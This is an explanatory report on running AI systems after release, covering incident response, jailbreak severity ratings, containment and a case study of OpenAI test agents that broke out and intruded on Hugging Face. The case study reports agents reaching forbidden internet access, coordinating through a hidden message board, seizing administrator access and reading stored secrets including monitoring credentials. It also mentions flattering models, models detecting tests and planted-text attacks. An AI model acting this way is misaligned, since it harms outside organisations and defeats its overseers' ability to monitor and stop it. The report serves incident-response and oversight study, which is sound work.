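# Running AI systems after release: incident response, updates, return to service and staffing

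## What does it mean to operate an AI system after release?

Operating an AI system after release means keeping it useful and within its limits while people depend on it. Operators watch what the system does, step in when it causes harm, revise its rules, take it out of service and decide when to return it to service. Companies that train AI models do this work, and so do the shops, banks and public offices that build services on other companies' models.

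AI systems need monitoring after release even if they were tested beforehand. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They found that pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out much of what happens in real use, and that an AI system can behave differently even when given the same input. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so a good test result may not carry over to ordinary use. Plans for acting on problems found through monitoring are scarce. One workshop participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

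### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed AI system consists of a model and everything around it that shapes its behaviour in use. Suppose a furniture retailer puts an assistant on its website to handle refunds. The retailer rents the model from a supplier. A system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a customer's first message, sets out the refund policy. A safety classifier, a smaller model, checks messages and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Tools let the assistant look up an order, pay a refund or pass the customer to a member of staff, and access rules stop it from paying more than $200 without a human's approval. Staff read a sample of conversations each day and watch the refund totals. The software that runs the model on the supplier's machines is also part of the system, and it has caches and default settings that the retailer never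 sees.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, use a refund assistant much like this one to show how the parts interact. At round r the system has a state, Sᵣ: the user's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved material such as the refund policy, the tools on offer, and the surrounding world (the order database, the clock, the support queue). The model turns that state into text, Yᵣ. Software reads an action, Aᵣ, out of the text, the action brings back an observation, Oᵣ, and the observation goes into the next state:

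Sᵣ → Yᵣ → Aᵣ → Oᵣ → Sᵣ₊₁

The model's weights, the numbers set during training, are used only at the first arrow in this chain. A reworded policy, a renamed database field or a stricter rule for reading the text can change what the assistant does even when the weights stay the same.

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that the model had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. On 26 March it shipped a caching change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier steps. On 16 April a new line in the system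 prompt capped final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop. Developers who used Anthropic's models directly, through its programming interface, were not affected, which is evidence that the model was not the cause.

An AI system's output can change even when the prompt and settings stay the same. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared runs of 80 multi-step tasks with and without the server reusing stored results from earlier computations. With reuse off, repeated runs matched token for token in all ten configurations (a token is a word or a piece of one). With reuse on, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, departed from its output without reuse in 37.4% of tasks at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% after compression to four bits. Reuse changes the order in which the machine adds numbers, which slightly alters the rounding and occasionally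 leads the model to pick a different token. This makes outputs less repeatable, though a companion test on school mathematics found no detectable net change in accuracy.

### How it differs from ordinary software

A language model can respond differently to identical inputs, whereas a payroll program given the same figures twice will normally produce the same payslip. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the software around it often draws one at random. Two customers with the same complaint about the same sofa may therefore get different responses, one a refund and the other a clarifying question. Fixing the seed of the random draw helps only if everything else stays the same, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed cannot keep a web page or a database row from changing. Developers are also losing some of the controls. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*,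 the company removed temperature, the setting that governs how much chance enters the draw, from the October 2026 version of its programming interface.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the variation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran each task five times, scored it (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. Scores stayed low across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, although accuracy rose a great deal. The results cover only two benchmarks, and the newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. Operators can still use the same calculation on their own cases.

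When ordinary software breaks, it often stops or prints an error. A language model that has gone wrong usually goes on writing fluent sentences. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that caused no crash but led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it even though some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI concluded that something was wrong only after watching live use for two days. Staff changed the system prompt that night and began returning ChatGPT to the earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours. Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026, when the first complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary user feedback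 and its own tests did not at first reproduce them. Status pages have only a vague label for the problem. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) is a public incident notice about a single model, and its first entry did not specify whether the answers had become worse or just slow.

Attackers target ordinary software too, but they can attack a language model with a plain sentence. The retailer's limits on the assistant depend partly on the system prompt and the model's training, so a customer can keep rephrasing a request until one version gets past them. Attackers can also plant text for the assistant to read. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which attackers steered a system's later actions by planting material in its document store or memory. Every tool and data source the retailer connects gives attackers another way in.

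Programmers can check a tax program against the tax code, but no document lists the right reply to everything a customer might type. Even test sets with answer keys contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used a simulated airline help desk and left out 24 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found problems such as wrong keys and ambiguous instructions. On the remaining 26, the agents were markedly more accurate. They also looked less overconfident, because a confident correct answer counts as a mistake when the key is wrong. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability means little until someone has written down what counts as failure, under which conditions the claim holds and what evidence supports it. The retailer's list of failures would have to include a correct refund that the assistant reached by reading another customer's file.

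### States and moves

A deployed system can be treated as always being in one of five states. A system on trial serves a few users or works under close supervision. A system in service is open to all its intended users. A restricted system still runs, but with fewer users, fewer tools or tighter limits. A withdrawn system serves nobody but may return, while a retired system has left service for good. Each move between states needs a trigger, evidence, a named approver and a record. The sections that follow are organized around these states, though no industry standard prescribes them.

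Suppliers publish their own schemes, which mostly cover the planned phasing out of models. Microsoft sorts the models in its cloud catalogue into preview, generally available, legacy, deprecated and retired, and normally sets the retirement date 18 months after general release. Anthropic has four stages (active, legacy, deprecated and retired) and gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Neither scheme includes a stage for a model that a company withdraws because of a fault and hopes to bring back, although Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model early over security or compliance problems.

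The options between leaving a model running and switching it off come from cybersecurity. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) follows NIST's guidance on computer security incidents and lists what a developer can do short of switching a model off: block certain users, cap the number of requests, remove a feature or forbid a use. Its more severe measures include a ban on redeployment until independent reviewers approve. Operating AI systems after release also draws on the running of large online services, where software teams were converging by 2008 on DevOps, which builds automated testing and monitoring into everyday development.

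The retailer's record for its assistant might read as follows.

| Week | Move | Trigger | Evidence | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enters trial | Build complete | 300 old refund cases, five runs each | Head of customer service |
| 9 | On trial → in service | Trial period ends | Staff recheck a sample of its refund decisions by hand | Head of customer service |
| 23 | In service → restricted | Late refunds triple in three days | 31 conversations, all after a prompt edit | Engineer on call |
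| 24 | Restricted → withdrawn | A customer obtains a stranger's address | Two staff members reproduce the leak | Duty manager |
| 27 | Withdrawn → restricted | Fix ready | The leak and 200 variants of it fail; the old refund cases pass | Security lead, who did not write the fix |
| 30 | Restricted → in service | Three weeks without a new fault | Daily conversation samples; refund tests with the tool restored | Head of customer service |
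| 70 | In service → retired | Supplier retires the model | Replacement has passed its own trial | Head of customer service |

The move in week 9 might not have gone ahead. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot. Developers sometimes hold a model back. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

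The trouble in week 23 began with a constraint update in week 22, when a product manager added a system prompt instruction to be generous with loyal customers. A constraint is any rule that limits what a deployed system may do, whether it is in the training, instructions, filters or access rights. Because the assistant stayed in service, nobody treated the edit as a move or reran the refund test cases. Pan and colleagues would call that the error, because evidence applies only to the configuration that produced it, and a change of prompt, policy, tool or model calls for fresh tests of whatever it affects.

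An incident is an event in which a deployed system causes harm or breaks a limit set for it, and which requires a response. Incident response covers the moves down the scale in weeks 23 and 24. The on-call engineer first removed the refund tool, before anyone knew the cause. After reading the conversations, she did a rollback, which is a return to an earlier version or setting. In this case, she restored the previous prompt. That stopped the bad refunds but recovered none of the money. It also didn't fix the fault behind the leaked address, which was that the order-lookup tool had not checked whose order it was showing since week 1. If a tester had found this fault before any customer did, it would have been a near miss.

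Re-admission is the decision to return a withdrawn or restricted system to service, together with the tests that support that decision. It takes up two rows, weeks 27 and 30, because the retailer first brought the assistant back without its refund tool. The trigger in week 27, a finished fix, calls for some caution. It is a reason to start testing, but a retailer with a long telephone queue will be tempted to bring the assistant back as soon as the fix is finished.

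The supplier set the date of the event in the last row. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and automatically moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. Customers could opt out of automatic upgrades, but a deployment with that setting stops working on the retirement date. If a retailer in that position hasn't already tested the replacement, it gets a new model on the same day that most of its old evidence stops applying.

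The table has no row for staff turnover, though turnover affects every row. Suppose the engineer from week 23 and the product manager both leave in week 40. The on-call rota now lists someone who has never switched off the refund tool. A new colleague reads the system prompt, finds nothing in it about loyal customers, assumes this is an oversight and adds a line. Rao and colleagues list hiring and training qualified people among the barriers to monitoring deployed systems, and four of their report's eight authors had left NIST by the time it came out.

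## How is an incident with a deployed model handled, step by step?

Companies handle an incident with a deployed model much as security teams handle a network break-in. They prepare, detect the problem, judge its severity, contain it, save the evidence, look for the cause, repair the fault, restore service and revise their plans. O'Brien and colleagues adapted this cycle in 2023 for developers of frontier models, the most capable models of the time, and grouped the steps into four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. Their framework works only while the developer controls access to the model, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

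Others have since filled in parts that the 2023 paper left open. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* sets time limits for the response, and Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for one kind of incident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies the same cycle to systems that escape human control. Most of the work directly relevant to that problem is less than a year old. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers ranked incident response playbooks, which are ready-made response plans, third among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security.

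### Preparation and detection

Developers can settle questions in advance that staff would otherwise argue about during the incident. O'Brien and colleagues ask developers to list the threats they expect, set a trigger for each and write down who does what. One of their triggers is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Staff then hold an emergency meeting and restrict access. Customers in safety-critical work keep the current model, and everyone else goes back to the previous one. This only works if the developer already knows which customers do safety-critical work. Those customers also need a fallback, such as ordinary software or human operators, in case they lose the model too.

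The plan has to name who can act. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic action where a person would be too slow, such as a filter blocking an answer that explains how to make a pathogen, and human judgement where automatic triggers miss something. They also describe the Andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. Amazon similarly lets its customer-service agents withdraw a defective product from sale. Staff should also rehearse. NVIDIA's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes regular safety drills, and Microsoft recommends at least one exercise a year on an AI-specific problem, such as a new type of harm or a fault with no obvious cause.

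Warnings can come from repeated tests of the live model, automatic checks on requests and answers, outside researchers, users or the press. Microsoft suggests watching for unusual outputs, sudden rises in user reports and shifts in the safety classifier's confidence. Analysts then sort the alerts into real incidents, harmless activity such as an authorised test, and false alarms. Too many false alarms cause people to stop paying attention.

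Slow detection can do more damage than slow decisions. Suppose a fault produces 200 harmful outputs an hour, and staff take six hours to notice it, two to decide what to do and one to do it:

200 × (6 + 2 + 1) = 1,800 harmful outputs

If monitoring catches the fault in half an hour and nothing else changes, the total falls to 200 × 3.5 = 700 harmful outputs. If the fault goes unnoticed for six hours, even an instant decision would leave a total of 1,400. The total can fall below 700 if someone may act before the final decision. Suppose the engineer on call cuts traffic to a quarter as soon as the alert arrives, and harmful outputs fall in proportion. The first half hour then produces 100 harmful outputs and the remaining three hours produce 150, for a total of 250.

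### Judging severity

Triage means deciding which incidents need attention first. Security teams often count the records an attacker has exposed, but Microsoft advises them to also consider who is affected and in what setting. A wrong answer about medicine is more serious than a wrong answer in a trivia game, even if the model makes both mistakes equally often. Microsoft also recommends adding categories for AI-specific harms, but warns that they complicate triage and will confuse untrained staff.

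Jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, have been especially hard to rank. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed four criteria for ranking them, which the company was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported that a fuller draft for cybersecurity followed within days.

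To see how the criteria work, suppose a researcher spends months finding a prompt that makes a coding model write a working attack on one flaw in a hospital's scheduling software. No other tool can produce the attack. The researcher tells only the developer. For simplicity, the last column shows a score from 0 to 4 for each criterion.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
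| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts | 4 |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and types of attack | 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | 3 |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online | 0 |

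The total is 7. If someone posts the prompt online a month later, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 11, although the model has not changed. If ordinary security scanners can later find and exploit the same flaw, capability gain drops to 0, scoring stops, and the case counts as informational even though the prompt is public.

Anthropic converts the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and intends each level to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors may raise the level but never lower it. In the hospital case, they might do so if the same software runs in thousands of hospitals, or if the developer has no quick way to block the prompt. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity.

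Measuring how much capability a jailbreak adds over existing tools makes sense, because that is what an attacker gains. But Anthropic also had a stake in that criterion. It proposed the scale while restoring Claude Fable 5, a model it had suspended after the US government learned of a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers. Anthropic's own tests showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the jailbreak would score low. Outside testers already complain that developers assess their own work. Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is and decide alone when to fix it.

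The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, took up the idea in November 2026. It proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These are close to three of Anthropic's four criteria.

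### Containment

Microsoft's rule is to contain an incident first and investigate it afterwards, and the company divides its response into three stages. In the first hour, staff block known bad inputs, turn on content filters and restrict access. Over the first 24 hours, they use automated pattern analysis to extend the blocks to variants of the same attack. Over the following days or weeks, they fix the source of the problem, which may mean changing a classifier, the model or the wider system. A company should be able to carry out at least one containment measure within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even without knowing the cause. Because the 60 minutes begin only when the incident is declared, a team that takes six hours to notice the fault in the earlier example and then meets the target still lets through 1,400 harmful outputs.

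O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams may deliberately leave an intruder undisturbed for a while to learn who they are and what they want. When a public model is giving harmful answers, however, every hour spent watching it exposes more people to harm.

The main containment measures, from mildest to most severe, are as follows.

| Measure | What staff do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block one kind of request | Add a filter rule or retrain a safety classifier | Some harmless requests fail, and attackers rephrase |
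| Limit users | Ban accounts, cap requests per hour or serve only approved customers | Honest users lose access or wait longer |
| Remove a tool | Switch off payments, web browsing or code execution | Tasks go unfinished or return to human staff |
| Rollback | Restore an earlier model, prompt or setting | Users lose later improvements, and old faults may return |
| Full withdrawal | Stop serving the model to anyone | Customers' products break, and some customers leave for a competitor |

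Even the mildest measure has drawbacks. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic reduced the disruption by sending blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling the user.

A company can block some users and not others only if it can tell them apart. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to block foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Restricting access by country is easier. OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data (Popchanovska,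 Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, 2026).

An approved list can also fail under attack. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that get past a company's filters. The company considers keeping access open for its approved customers, but the attackers could hijack those accounts, so it withdraws the model completely. Rollback can fail too, because the earlier version may have the same fault. The retailer's order-lookup tool had been leaking since week 1, so no earlier version of the assistant was safe. O'Brien and colleagues suggest also withdrawing an older model when the developer can't tell whether it has the fault.

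### Evidence, cause and repair

Containment can destroy evidence. If the retailer's engineer overwrites the faulty system prompt before anyone copies it, nobody can reproduce the bad refunds to see what went wrong. Staff need to save the prompt, conversations, tool calls and settings as they stood during the incident. Microsoft warns that ordinary security monitoring doesn't record unusual outputs or changes in classifier confidence, and that privacy settings often reduce the logs further. Keeping everything would put more customers' private messages at risk, so the company has to decide beforehand what it will keep and for how long.

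A harmful answer can arise from a combination of training data, a retrieved document and the user's wording, so investigators may never find a single cause. Repair has to start even if they have only narrowed the possibilities. Microsoft treats lists of blocked phrases as a stopgap and calls for a watch period after each of its three stages, because a single passing test proves little. If a fault appears once in 100 tries, a single test will miss it 99% of the time. Staff would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

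Recovery can take much longer than containment. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company raises its cap on how many prompts customers can send each hour, and agents built on its model soon run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company quickly restores the old cap for most customers, but takes several months to identify the attackers and add new protections before it raises the cap again. Testing before raising the cap is as important as fixing the problem.

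Follow-up includes telling customers what happened, compensating them where necessary and using the lessons to update the list of threats and triggers. Reporting laws may also set deadlines for telling the authorities. Microsoft also includes care for the responders, who may spend days reading violent or abusive material. Rotating them leaves fewer people on duty, but exhausted people make poor judgements.

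### What organisations have done after incidents

Popchanovska and colleagues studied how organisations, courts and regulators reportedly responded to AI incidents. They used a language model to extract the actions that followed each incident from 9,705 entries in three public databases, with each entry represented by one news article. The model then classified 6,893 of the entries, giving each up to five labels from a list of 32 types of response in eight categories.

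Operational measures, such as investigating the incident or restoring service, accounted for 30% to 35% of the labels, depending on the database. Transparency measures, such as publishing an incident report, accounted for 26% to 30%. Governance changes and technical safeguards together made up only about 15%.

The researchers counted the other four categories by entry, so their shares overlap. Legal and regulatory action appeared in 34% to 45% of classified entries, restrictions on a system or its use in 20% to 25%, financial measures such as compensation in 13% to 16%, and denial or avoidance in 3% to 4%. Investigations were the most common single response, at 30% to 43%.

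These figures reflect news coverage more than company practice. News outlets report lawsuits, but they usually don't report an engineer's overnight change to a filter, and they rarely cover a company's silence. The labels also include both promised and completed actions. They are reasonably consistent as labels go. On a test sample of 300 entries, the model's choices matched those of each of two human annotators more closely than the annotators' choices matched each other.

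Public records of individual incidents sometimes show little containment. None of the five entries about lawyers who cited AI-invented cases in court filings recorded any restriction on the AI tools, and the courts punished the lawyers instead. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, the airline said it would update the chatbot but refused him a refund. A tribunal in British Columbia then ordered it to pay about C$812.

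### Automatic response for agents

An agent that uses tools can do damage within seconds, before an engineer reads the alert. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that makes the agent respond to its own incidents. A developer writes rules in almost plain English, each with a trigger, a check and a remedy. In one example, the trigger is any use of the agent's Python tool. The check is whether a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and look for others. The agent runs the check right after using the tool. If it finds an incident, it applies the remedy, abandons its task and writes a new rule, called a guardrail, that blocks similar plans before the agent can carry them out.

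The researchers tested AIR on three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote code, one handled objects in a simulated home and one used a web browser. They counted only tasks in which the agent caused an incident, and people judged the results.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Remedied | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 that allowed a remedy | 535 |
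| Home | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

In 18 of the code agent's 25 risk categories, including deleting sensitive files or posting them online, the researchers did not score remedies because the damage was irreversible. In these cases, the system could only prevent the next such incident.

Two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system, tested whether each part was necessary. Without written remedies, the agent had to work out its own. Its success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the home and from 98% to 77% in the browser, and it took about 30% longer to respond. The other ablation tested guardrails over three rounds of the same tasks. The code agent caused 54 incidents in 100 tasks in the first round, when it had no guardrails, then 6 and then none. The home agent's incidents fell from 67 to 5 to 2, and the browser agent's, on 50 tasks, from 8 to 1 to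 none. Because the tasks were repeated, the drop is good evidence that guardrails prevent recurrence but weaker evidence that they prevent new kinds of incident.

The main results also somewhat overstate AIR's performance, because the researchers wrote the rules from the same risk categories they tested. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection fell to 85% for the code agent and 89% for the browser agent, and some remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, though the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks for other reasons. AIR also made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer. An operator could reasonably use such rules for a few known dangers that need a response within seconds, and leave unfamiliar incidents to people. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing cases to a person when the agent reports low confidence.

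### The cost of acting early

Acting early hurts the company immediately through lost sales, broken customer products and bad publicity, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. If the alarm is false, the company has taken these losses for no benefit, and a competitor that ignored a similar warning may have gained its customers. O'Brien and colleagues accept these objections and expect the problem to grow as more businesses build on each model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it made things up, but few products depended on either.

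The earlier example shows how a company's incentives can differ from society's. Cutting traffic to a quarter reduced the total from 700 harmful outputs to 250, preventing 450. Suppose each harmful output does $50 of damage and the three-hour cut costs the company $6,000. If the fault is real, the cut prevents $22,500 of damage, so society gains on average whenever the chance of a real fault is above 27%. If the company bears only a tenth of the damage, the cut saves it at most $2,250, so it loses money by acting even when it is certain that the fault is real.

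Some of the replies from O'Brien and colleagues describe ways to make acting less harmful to customers. Narrow measures disrupt fewer customers than a withdrawal, and approved lists can protect those who would suffer most. A company can also write the right to restrict its model into its contracts and agree on fallbacks in advance, so that customers know what to expect. These steps strengthen the case for a mild, reversible measure in the first hour more than the case for full withdrawal, which can itself endanger people if an emergency service relies on the model and has no substitute.

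The remaining replies change which companies lose money. Regulators can penalise companies that fail to follow their own response plans, and common industry standards can stop a careless company from profiting when a careful one suspends its model. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest financial incentives for shutting down when necessary. No single developer can put these measures in place, and without them the company in the example would still lose at least $3,750 by suspending its model when it should.

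## What did OpenAI's Hugging Face incident show about detection and escalation?

In July 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI hacking test left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the weeks before, OpenAI staff had found the agents misbehaving three times, and each time testing continued or soon restarted. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the times of many events to the minute, so outsiders can work out how long each step of the response took.

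The agents ran mainly on an internal research model that few OpenAI staff used and that the company never meant to release. The case still bears on models in service, because a model used inside a company also needs alarms, on-call staff and someone with the power to stop it, and because the incident harmed another company's live service. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI sells this model, but for the test it had removed safeguards that the customers' version has, so that it could measure what the models could do without them. In OpenAI's later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. The case is therefore better evidence of how a company responds than of how its public products behave.

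| Date (2026) | Event | Days from start of breach |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees forbidden messaging and internet access | About 45 before |
| 27 June | On-call staff trace a security alert to the agents and let the test run | 14 before |
| 4–5 July | An internal service fails, and OpenAI opens a security incident | 6 before |
| 6–7 July | Staff rebuild the service and restart the tests | 4 before |
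| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 after |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | 9 after |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the model family | 12 to 18 after |

### Warnings before the breach

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board on an internal software service, where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they were supposed to have no access. OpenAI has not said which team this was or whom it told. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day as the technical report, OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident. The leaders who handled the July outage did not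 know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using the internal service both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The diagnosis was right, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the evening before, but responders apparently discovered this only on 5 July.

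By then the agents had overloaded the service, causing it to fail late on 4 July. Responders took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running in the early hours of 6 July and reported the flaw to the software's maker the same day. As a response to a break-in, this was quick and orderly.

The tests restarted on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were back on the internet by another route. The rebuild had closed one hole and wiped the message board as a side effect, but the agents still had the same tasks and habits, and they had a new board that afternoon. A watch period of the kind Microsoft recommends might have caught this on the first day, if someone had been watching the agents as well as the service.

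### From the breach to the shutdown

The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control in several parts of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, according to the company timeline that the blogger skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That averages about 80 actions every half hour.

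Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about whether its own data was affected. Some OpenAI staff had already seen agents reach the internet, and others had traced an attack on OpenAI's own network to a hacking test. Nobody at OpenAI connected these facts with Hugging Face's announcement for another three days.

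At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's own network started the company's main response. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took over a research cluster. This activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach.

Responders made the link to Hugging Face from saved evidence on 20 July, when they found the company's credentials in files that the agents had left on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

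By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work on the model family and secured the weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped training and using the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down another little-used version it had found. A company needs to know where every copy of a model is running before it can withdraw the model completely.

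### Why the warnings went no further

The three alarms before the link, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all came from tools that monitor machines and networks, not from tools that monitor what a model is trying to do. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the researchers running the test got no warning from OpenAI's monitoring, and that the company learned of the breach about a week late.

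OpenAI already had a suitable tool in chain-of-thought monitoring, which uses one model to read another's written reasoning and actions and flag signs of trouble. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes a version that checked tens of millions of sessions by internal coding agents and flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes. But OpenAI had not switched its monitors on for the hacking tests, which arguably needed them most because they had the fewest other safeguards.

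The way OpenAI sorted problems probably mattered as much. In a September statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend, largely as a research question and reported such findings in research publications. For the Hugging Face case, it followed a traditional security playbook. Nobody is called in at night over a research finding, and a security playbook aims to close the hole and restore service. If staff filed the May sighting under research and the July outage under security, nobody had the job of asking whether these agents should keep running. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that OpenAI first saw the episode mainly as a security breach and later as part of a wider pattern in its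 models.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in 2023 after supporting an attempt to remove its chief executive, blamed AI companies for moving too fast to do things well. The same article reported that staff had not noticed the escapes at first. OpenAI's technical report, published two weeks later, is less flattering because it shows that some staff did notice, but the warning stalled.

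Why the escalation stalled is still unclear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning and, unlike the separate investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, almost none of the models' own words. The on-call staff of 27 June may have thought the activity harmless or lacked the authority to stop it. Fear of commercial losses, which can deter a company from suspending a product, is a weak explanation because no customer depended on the test. OpenAI also accepts different amounts of blame in its two accounts, conceding in one that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response and in the other that they "should have".

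### The revised response process

As written, OpenAI's new rules address most of these gaps. The company is drawing up a list, ranked by severity, of events that staff must escalate, such as unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round a boundary or another organisation's security controls. Under that list, staff would have had to escalate what the team saw in late May.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When a monitor finds something worrying, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the staff paged may end the experiment themselves. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them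 to pause the activity. The company is also building tools to halt every run of a given type at once and to stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

Under the new pause rule, a run continues after a severe alert only if staff can show that nothing is wrong. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, though they had just confirmed that the activity was real. If that alert had ranked as severe, the rule would have stopped the test 14 days before the breach. On 19 July, a pause within 30 minutes of the 12:03 alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

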